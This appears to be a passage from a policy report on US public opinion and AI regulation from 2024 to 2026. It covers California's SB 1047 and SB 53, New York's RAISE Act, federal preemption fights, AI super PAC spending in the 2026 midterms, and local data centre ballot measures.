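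Trump has not persuaded most Republicans to oppose regulation. A third of them said in October that his administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 61 percent wanted stricter rules. Republicans were hearing different messages from their own side, because Steve Bannon, a well-known Trump ally, had joined the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders in calling for federal action. Only about half of each party told AP-NORC that their own party was better able to handle AI.

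If Republican leaders united against a particular bill, they would have more influence than Trump has had while they disagree. In the experiment on the nuclear ban treaty, a single message about weak enforcement cut support by 19 points. A loss of that size would still leave a majority of 59 percent for mandatory standards over no regulation, but it would reduce support for required review over voluntary review from 65 percent to 46.

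## AI bills in the states and in Congress, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, before most of these polls, California legislators passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made the developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. An early version passed the state Senate 32 to 1, and the first count in the final Assembly vote was 41 to 9, according to the magazine The American Prospect. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

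### What SB 1047 required

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft, write a detailed safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," which mostly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

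Developers would have needed an outside audit every year from 2026, and would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. For the most serious violations, the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

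### Four polls on one bill

Both sides of the SB 1047 debate cited polls to show that Californians agreed with them. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found the most support. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found a smaller majority, and Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) found more opposition than support. The institute then wrote another poll with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation, and published it as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

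| Poll of likely voters, 2024 | What people read about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Companies must test for catastrophic risks and add reasonable safeguards | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI, July | A short description, with arguments on both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | A new agency, heavy fines for startups and companies leaving the state | 28% | 46% |
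| AIPI with Ball, September | A description and arguments that both sides had agreed | 62% | 25% |

Rosenblatt's question described fines of tens of millions of dollars for "small startup companies" that disobeyed "state bureaucrats." The bill would have covered companies that spent $100 million training a model or $10 million adapting one, which few small startups do. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists which developers the bill covered among several points that opponents had misrepresented. Rosenblatt's respondents had also just read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. Just before the final votes, the state Chamber of Commerce was promoting a poll, apparently this one, that found a plurality against the bill.

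The Binder question was also one-sided because it gave no argument against the bill. The September poll is the most trustworthy because each side could object to wording that favoured the other. It suggests that about 60 percent supported SB 1047 after hearing the main objections.

Support fell below half when a later question named prominent people on each side. After reading that Elon Musk, the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and most of the legislature supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi and many startups opposed it, 48 percent sided with supporters and 33 percent with critics. Support fell from 68 to 50 percent among Democrats and from 53 to 47 percent among Republicans. Pelosi is a Democrat, so elite cues could explain the larger drop among Democrats, but the later question also gave new arguments and asked which side people agreed with more.

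### Newsom's veto

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. A month before Newsom acted on the bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called its requirements premature and asked him to veto it (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Supporters included a large service workers' union and the advocacy group Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the bill.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security." He also thought it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

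Newsom's objection about size doesn't explain his later decisions well. A year after the veto, he signed a law that uses the same computing threshold and places its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Two changes could each explain why he signed. The expert group he appointed after the veto had published its recommendations, and the new bill demanded much less of companies.

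Both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047, but it failed at a veto point when Governor Newsom rejected it. Legislators could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but they have not overridden a governor in more than 40 years. Newsom's motive is less clear. His veto message noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and their presence gave him a reason to avoid upsetting the industry even without lobbying.

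Low salience probably made the veto safer for Newsom. He could not run for governor again, and there is little evidence that many voters would have judged him on this bill if he ran for another office. Economic Security California Action complained in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that he had disregarded the public. In the Binder survey, 61 percent of respondents had called AI safety rules a very important priority for the state, but nobody had asked them to rank those rules against housing or crime.

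### What survived in California and New York

Newsom signed the replacement, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model they release. The law also protects employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers.

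The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns." They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and limited some incident reports to events that had caused actual harm. The analysis names business and technology groups as the opponents, so it is unusually direct evidence that industry influenced a law.

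New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul initially proposed cutting the fines to $1 million and giving companies 15 days to report an incident, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. Industry groups that had held fundraisers for her lobbied hard during the negotiations. She signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, which they did in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

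The table compares SB 1047 and SB 53 with both versions of New York's RAISE Act. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* is the source for the fines in the original version.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act, as passed 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on compliance | Outside audit every year | No required audit | Annual safety review | No required outside audit |
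| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York legislators kept the reporting deadline in the RAISE Act but gave up most of the fines. The final act also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new state office will have power to write rules under the act, so its requirements could still change.

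Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined $1 million for breaking its own safety plan (Morrison Foerster 2025). That is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company subject to the law's strictest duties. The state does not set standards for the plan, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. The 77 percent in the Binder poll supported compulsory testing and safeguards, but SB 53 only requires companies to describe how they handle them.

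Both states therefore acted on the subject that worried the public, but adopted weaker policies than most people had supported. The governors' veto power gave them a strong bargaining position. In California, the legislature's analysis shows whose objections led to the cuts, but not whether Newsom would have signed a stronger bill if companies had accepted one.

### A divided industry

The AI industry was divided over SB 53, which Anthropic supported while several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded changes. Anthropic had been less enthusiastic about SB 1047 and asked legislators to soften it. AIPI responded with *Poll*, a survey in which 65 percent of voters backed the stronger version. After legislators made some of the changes, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

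Anthropic had little to lose by supporting SB 53, because it already published a safety plan and the law would make its large competitors do the same. This helps explain why the company could accept a law based on disclosure more easily than one with audits and large fines, though it doesn't mean its support was insincere. Its support also let legislators say that a leading developer thought the law workable. Divisions among contractors had similarly weakened the defence of the second F-35 engine.

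The main AI developers have quickly increased their spending on federal lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Over the same years, Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to just over $3 million. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $26 million in 2025. These totals exclude state lobbying and election spending.

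Two companies that spend the same amount on lobbying may want opposite things, though the differences between companies may be narrowing. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) quotes the OpenAI lobbyist Chris Lehane calling for a "third path" that would avoid letting AI advance "without speed limits." A company can say this and still fight the details of every bill, so its position on audits and penalties will be a better test of whether it supports limits.

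### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

Many AI companies would rather follow one federal law than a different law in each state. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that 59 percent of voters opposed this moratorium, including Republicans by 50 percent to 31. Common Sense Media campaigns for online child safety rules and opposed the moratorium, but the AI Policy Institute's later survey also found little support for barring state rules.

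On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Veto points helped the public majority in this case, because those who wanted to block state laws had to pass something new. Supporters had put the moratorium in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority instead of 60 votes, but they could not get even a simple majority.

Divisions among Republican leaders seem to have decided the result. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing power over AI, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, and moved to strike the provision. Cruz voted to remove it once he was going to lose, so the 99 votes exaggerate how many senators opposed it. Public opinion may have made the governors and Blackburn more confident, but there is no direct evidence that it changed their minds.

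Supporters tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again. Donald Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that targeted what it called "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, as quoted by the law firm Davis Polk. The order provided for lawsuits against states and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money.

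An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. Trump had more success in Republican states. The lawyer David Stauss told Bracy that the administration had helped defeat AI bills in Utah and Florida. Trump therefore seems to have more influence on this issue over Republican legislators than over Republican voters, most of whom still want stricter regulation.

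### The federal bill that offered audits for preemption

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bargain in which Congress would regulate the largest developers and, for three years, stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how people use those models.

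The federal duties resembled California's, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and much the same definition of catastrophic risk. But the penalties could be far larger, at up to $1 million a day. The draft also included audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It was stricter in both respects than the state laws it would have replaced.

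Safety campaigners opposed the draft anyway. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new dangers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reported opposition from industry and labour groups. The Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026), published shortly before the draft, found majorities in Obernolte's own district against what it called his efforts to weaken AI laws, though few voters would endorse efforts described that way.

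National opinion on preemption was less hostile than these campaigners suggest. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, half of voters said they would let states regulate AI only until Congress passed its own law. Many of them might have accepted preemption if they thought the federal rules were strong enough. But the bill's supporters had no organised group of voters who could show legislators this, while opponents were already running advertisements in Trahan's state.

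On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the part on advanced AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill kept the independent audits and set uniform national standards. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

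### Why nothing comprehensive passed before the midterms

Republican leaders controlled which bills reached the floor, and they had little reason to hold a vote that would divide their party. Trump preferred voluntary rules. He had signed an order for voluntary reviews of new models days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft came out, and he announced the voluntary agreement with AI executives in September. Like Reagan's rival freeze resolution, these measures gave politicians a milder option to support.

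The dispute over preemption made compromise harder even among people who wanted federal rules. Many companies had little reason to accept a strict national law unless it replaced state laws, while campaigners feared that a weak national law would replace the state ones. Time was also short, since the FRONTIER Act appeared about 15 weeks before the election.

Greater public attention to AI had some effect. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that legislators had become more willing to regulate. But *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Agenda control and the president's position explain the lack of a law better than lobbying does, though lobbying may have influenced both.

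### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that they took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. Once Democrats take control, a popular AI bill will not need Republican leaders to schedule a vote on it.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicts that Congress will pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with compulsory tests and government approval for the most powerful models. He wrote the morning after the election, when it looked as if Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 in the House. They would then need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate.

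But Trump can still veto any federal bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. By Hashim's count, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members if every Democrat voted for the bill. Hashim thinks the midterm defeat could persuade Trump to sign one. That is possible, but Trump chose voluntary rules only weeks before the election.

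Democrats also disagree with each other. Bernie Sanders, who usually votes with them, and Representative Greg Casar want to curb work on superintelligence and halt new data centres. Scott Peters, a moderate who helped release the June draft, has called the discussion "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact," according to Bracy. A bill written for Sanders would lose some of the moderates and Republicans it needs, but changing it to suit Peters might remove much of what campaigners want.

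AI is not yet salient enough to settle these disputes. Hashim himself says it did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that it was rarely the main campaign issue. The new majority can still hold hearings and demand that company executives testify without Trump's agreement. Democrats also gained governorships and state legislative chambers, so states may act before Congress does.

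### Europe passed its law and then delayed part of it

The European Union passed a much broader law than any American government has. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The act bans a few uses of AI and regulates "high-risk" ones, such as choosing whom to hire or lend to. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

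The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying most of them until December 2027, and those for AI built into certain products until August 2028. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that the change would reduce companies' costs. Leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. The Trump administration had also criticised European technology rules.

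There is little sign that voters wanted the delay. In a 2024 EU survey, 84 percent of Europeans said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency, though more than 60 percent viewed its use there positively. The survey had no question about dates, and few people would know when a particular rule was due to start. Low salience made the delay easy, and industry pressure and leaders' worries about competitiveness motivated it. The missing standards were also a real problem, so some delay might have happened without any lobbying.

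The business leaders had also asked the EU to pause the rules for general-purpose models. It did not, and those rules have applied since August 2025. European law now places binding duties on frontier developers, although the rules for many everyday uses of AI do not apply yet.

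## AI money and data centre votes in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, the month after the Senate refused to block state AI laws, technology investors and executives launched a network of super PACs called Leading the Future with about $100 million. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. A rival network, Public First, started a few months later and supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

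The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. Leading the Future and Public First each have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

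AI super PACs have spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to help its allies and punish its critics. If other politicians see a critic lose and decide to keep quiet, the money can influence laws without changing any more elections, so the results of individual races only partly show what it achieved.

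### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law.

Reports differ on how much was spent to support Bores. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts Public First's share at about $13 million, and Stan puts it at about $15 million. Rogelberg's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* gives $19 million, which seems to include spending by other groups that favour AI safety rules. Sledge found in federal records that the two networks together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, of which roughly $13 million would have been for him. By any of these counts, his supporters outspent Leading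 the Future, but he lost to Micah Lasher by roughly 39 percent to 35.

Leading the Future defeated the candidate it had targeted, but the winner, Lasher, also supported regulating AI. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether voters want AI regulated. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

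The race is also weak evidence about the power of money. Lasher had the endorsements of the governor, the retiring congressman and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and most people expected him to win. A super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting him. With Leading the Future's $8 million, about $18 million worked against Bores, compared with between $13 million and $19 million for him, so neither side had a clear spending advantage whose effect could be tested.

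Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. By Calvin's account, the attacks made Bores a serious candidate. But Public First was also spending millions to make him better known, so it is unclear how much of his rise came from a backlash against the attacks.

Some evidence suggests that the attacks did not frighten other politicians. In Utah's primaries the same week, the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia won his race for a state Senate seat after criticising AI super PACs. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. But one state race can't show how many candidates elsewhere decided to avoid the subject, and such decisions rarely leave a record.

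### Money in the general election

The AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then pulled back. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. White (2026) puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas also lost after receiving smaller amounts of help from Alliance for a Better Future,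 a conservative AI group.

These defeats don't show that AI money drives voters away. Almost all of the losers were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, and they might have lost by more without the money. Public First's successes are equally hard to interpret. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado who lost his seat, but Democrats were winning such seats across the country. It also spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary supporting a Republican who won the nomination but lost in November.

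Super PACs' own win rates are even less informative. Fairshake announced that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. Fairshake had taken credit for Brown's 2024 defeat, but this time he won by about five points.

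Spending in a safe seat can't change who wins, but it may earn the gratitude of someone certain to sit in Congress, and it attracts less attention. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had avoided contested races because they realised how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If the observers are right, public opinion limited how the industry could use its money in elections, although it could still lobby the winners.

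### How far AI decided votes

Surveys taken around the election differ widely on how much AI mattered. The NBC, AP and TrueDot results below come from Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), except NBC's October poll, which comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The result from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, comes from Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

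| Survey | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| NBC, October | AI data centres were the country's most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |

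Most of the range comes from differences in what voters were asked, since a voter can call any number of issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important. In the same NBC exit poll, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89 percent said so of the cost of living. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy.

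TrueDot also ran an experiment on 1,952 registered voters. It asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33 percent said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey and had reason to want a low figure, but the random assignment makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote if the question assumes it did.

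Reason argues that data centres mattered more than the 3 percent suggests, because almost nobody would have named them in 2024 and people who named the cost of living may have been thinking partly of their electricity bills. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, so voters had less of a choice on the issue. Mills cites Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won, as governors who became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

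A CBS exit poll found that most voters who opposed data centres supported Democrats, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) concludes that the opposition helped the party. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, and most of them still voted Republican.

Low salience hurt opponents of data centres less than it has hurt supporters of background checks, because no group of voters felt strongly on the other side. Data centres have wealthy defenders, but a politician who turns against them would lose almost no votes, even if the gain might be only a point or two.

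### What the data centre measures restrict

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Lundry's separate tracker counts 46 of 47. The table uses Bonatesta's count, which includes both measures that voters approved to restrict data centres and measures that they rejected in order to stop data centres.

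| Type of measure | Number | What the result does | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Bars data centres of any size | Yes |
| Partial ban | 12 | Bars large data centres, or nearly all of them | Yes |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Pauses development | Yes |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Limits building to land with suitable zoning | Yes |
| Voter approval | 2 | Requires a local vote on large projects | Yes |
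| Financial guarantee | 1 | Makes developers who seek certain tax breaks provide a guarantee | Yes |
| Rejected site or project approvals | 6 | Blocks a rezoning, a new land use or the terms of a deal | Yes |
| Advisory votes | 9 | Tells officials what voters want | No |

Ohio held 21 of the votes. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. That limit would still allow a small facility for ordinary business computing, but it would rule out anything like the 800-megawatt, 11-building campus that a developer proposed for Janesville, Wisconsin. Ballotpedia News (2026) put the cost of that campus at $8 billion. Janesville's voters did not ban it, but any project on the site that costs more than $450 million now needs their approval.

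Lundry found that support for restrictions was highest in votes on specific data centre projects, where the restrictive side averaged 79 percent. It averaged 51 percent in votes on procedural rules that didn't mention data centres. The industry's only victory was against one of these rules in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a requirement for independent reviews and public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects.

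### Why these majorities took effect

The votes closely matched the polls. In the NBC and CBS exit polls, 76 percent of respondents opposed a data centre in their community, and the restrictive side won about 73 percent of the roughly 260,000 votes in Lundry's count. Republican opposition had cut the vote for background checks, but on data centres 62 percent of Republicans joined most Democrats in opposing them, and few politicians apart from Trump defended the industry. The towns that held votes were not a random sample, though. Citizens had started the process in more than half of the cases (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so opposition was probably stronger there to begin with.

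Many of the concerns were also local. When TrueDot asked what worried people most about data centres, 23 percent said higher electricity bills, 15 percent said strain on the power grid and 13 percent said water use. Another 15 percent named harm from AI itself. Most residents gave up little by voting no, since they could still use AI services that run in data centres elsewhere. Their town might lose tax revenue and construction jobs, but that evidently persuaded few of them.

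Opponents also faced very few veto points, since no committee chair or governor could stop them. In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to put the decision on the ballot and overturned it with about 80 percent of the vote. The developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer, so the vote blocked future projects more than the original one. Conserve Ohio, a citizens' group, supported charter amendments against large data centres in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Councils can't repeal these amendments by an ordinary vote.

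Statewide proposals met more obstacles. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, a consultancy that tracks state laws. Several Maine towns then approved their own moratoriums. In Ohio, 71 percent of people in an October poll by Bowling Green State University supported a temporary ban on new data centres. Campaigners for a permanent statewide ban on large data centres needed about 413,000 valid signatures from at least half of Ohio's counties by 1 July (Ohio State University Farm Office (2026)). The data centre measures that Ohioans voted on in November were all local. The same opinions produced binding rules in towns but not statewide, which is good evidence that the lawmaking process made the difference.

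### Nuclear power in Austria and Germany

Voters have stopped a civilian technology before. By 1978 Austria had built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted to switch it on. He put the question to a national referendum on 5 November that year and lost by 50.5 percent to 49.5, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power generation the next month, and the plant never operated.

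A majority of one percentage point therefore changed policy, while 72 percent support for a nuclear freeze did not. The referendum was about one finished plant, and Kreisky's government accepted the result. Some people may have voted no to damage Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost. He stayed in office, and his party won the next election.

Germany had no referendum, and its phase-out took much longer. The Greens, who had entered parliament during the missile protests, joined a national government in 1998. That government agreed with the power companies to close their reactors gradually, but Angela Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives in 2010. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused a disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Merkel ordered the oldest German reactors offline within days, but her party still lost the state of Baden-Württemberg,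 which it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. In June, parliament voted 513 to 79 to end nuclear power by 2022.

The disaster and the state election came so close together that it is hard to separate their effects, but anti-nuclear voters had a party that could take seats from Merkel's. Nobody has yet organised such a party around AI. The phase-out also outlasted the majority behind it, because status quo bias favoured the ban once it was law. An energy crisis delayed the closure of the last three reactors by a few months, and when they closed in April 2023, polls found that most Germans opposed the closure.

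Austria and Germany did not stop nuclear power elsewhere, and both continued to import some electricity from neighbours that used it. France kept its reactors, and the Czech Republic started new ones at Temelín, near the Austrian border, despite Austrian objections.

### Do limits on buildings slow AI?

AI companies can move their work more easily than power companies can. A model trained in Texas works as well for a customer in Ohio, so a developer turned away by one town can look for another with enough land and electricity. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, and only a few dozen voted on data centres in November. The new rules also do not apply to existing buildings, and Ohio already has more than 200 operating data centres.

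Many voters seem willing to accept data centres as long as they are built somewhere else. In a Stockton University poll, people in New Jersey split evenly, 40 percent to 40, on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. Some places will also welcome them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the webinar Mills describes that parts of the country are looking for economic development and that a national ban would be a mistake.

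Moving a project still takes time, and the best sites are limited by available power. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) warns that restrictions could substantially reduce AI capacity, because the largest proposed data centres are designed to train and run AI models. MultiState sells companies advice on such laws, so it has a reason to stress the threat. Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the election. Investors may have shared MultiState's concern, but Democrats had also just won both chambers of Congress, so it is unclear how much of the fall the local votes caused.

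Even a successful limit on data centres would be an indirect way to make AI safer. It might slow the growth of the computing power that companies need to train larger models. But a company with less computing power might use a larger share of it for its most advanced systems and a smaller share for ordinary customers.

Statewide pauses would be harder for developers to avoid than town bans. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for them, and Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in Texas, promised to halt new approvals until the legislature could pass restrictions. Texas and Georgia are major sites of data centre construction, so a long pause in both could delay projects that companies cannot quickly replace. But the governors will face legislators, courts and companies that a town's voters could bypass, and developers could still build in other states or abroad.
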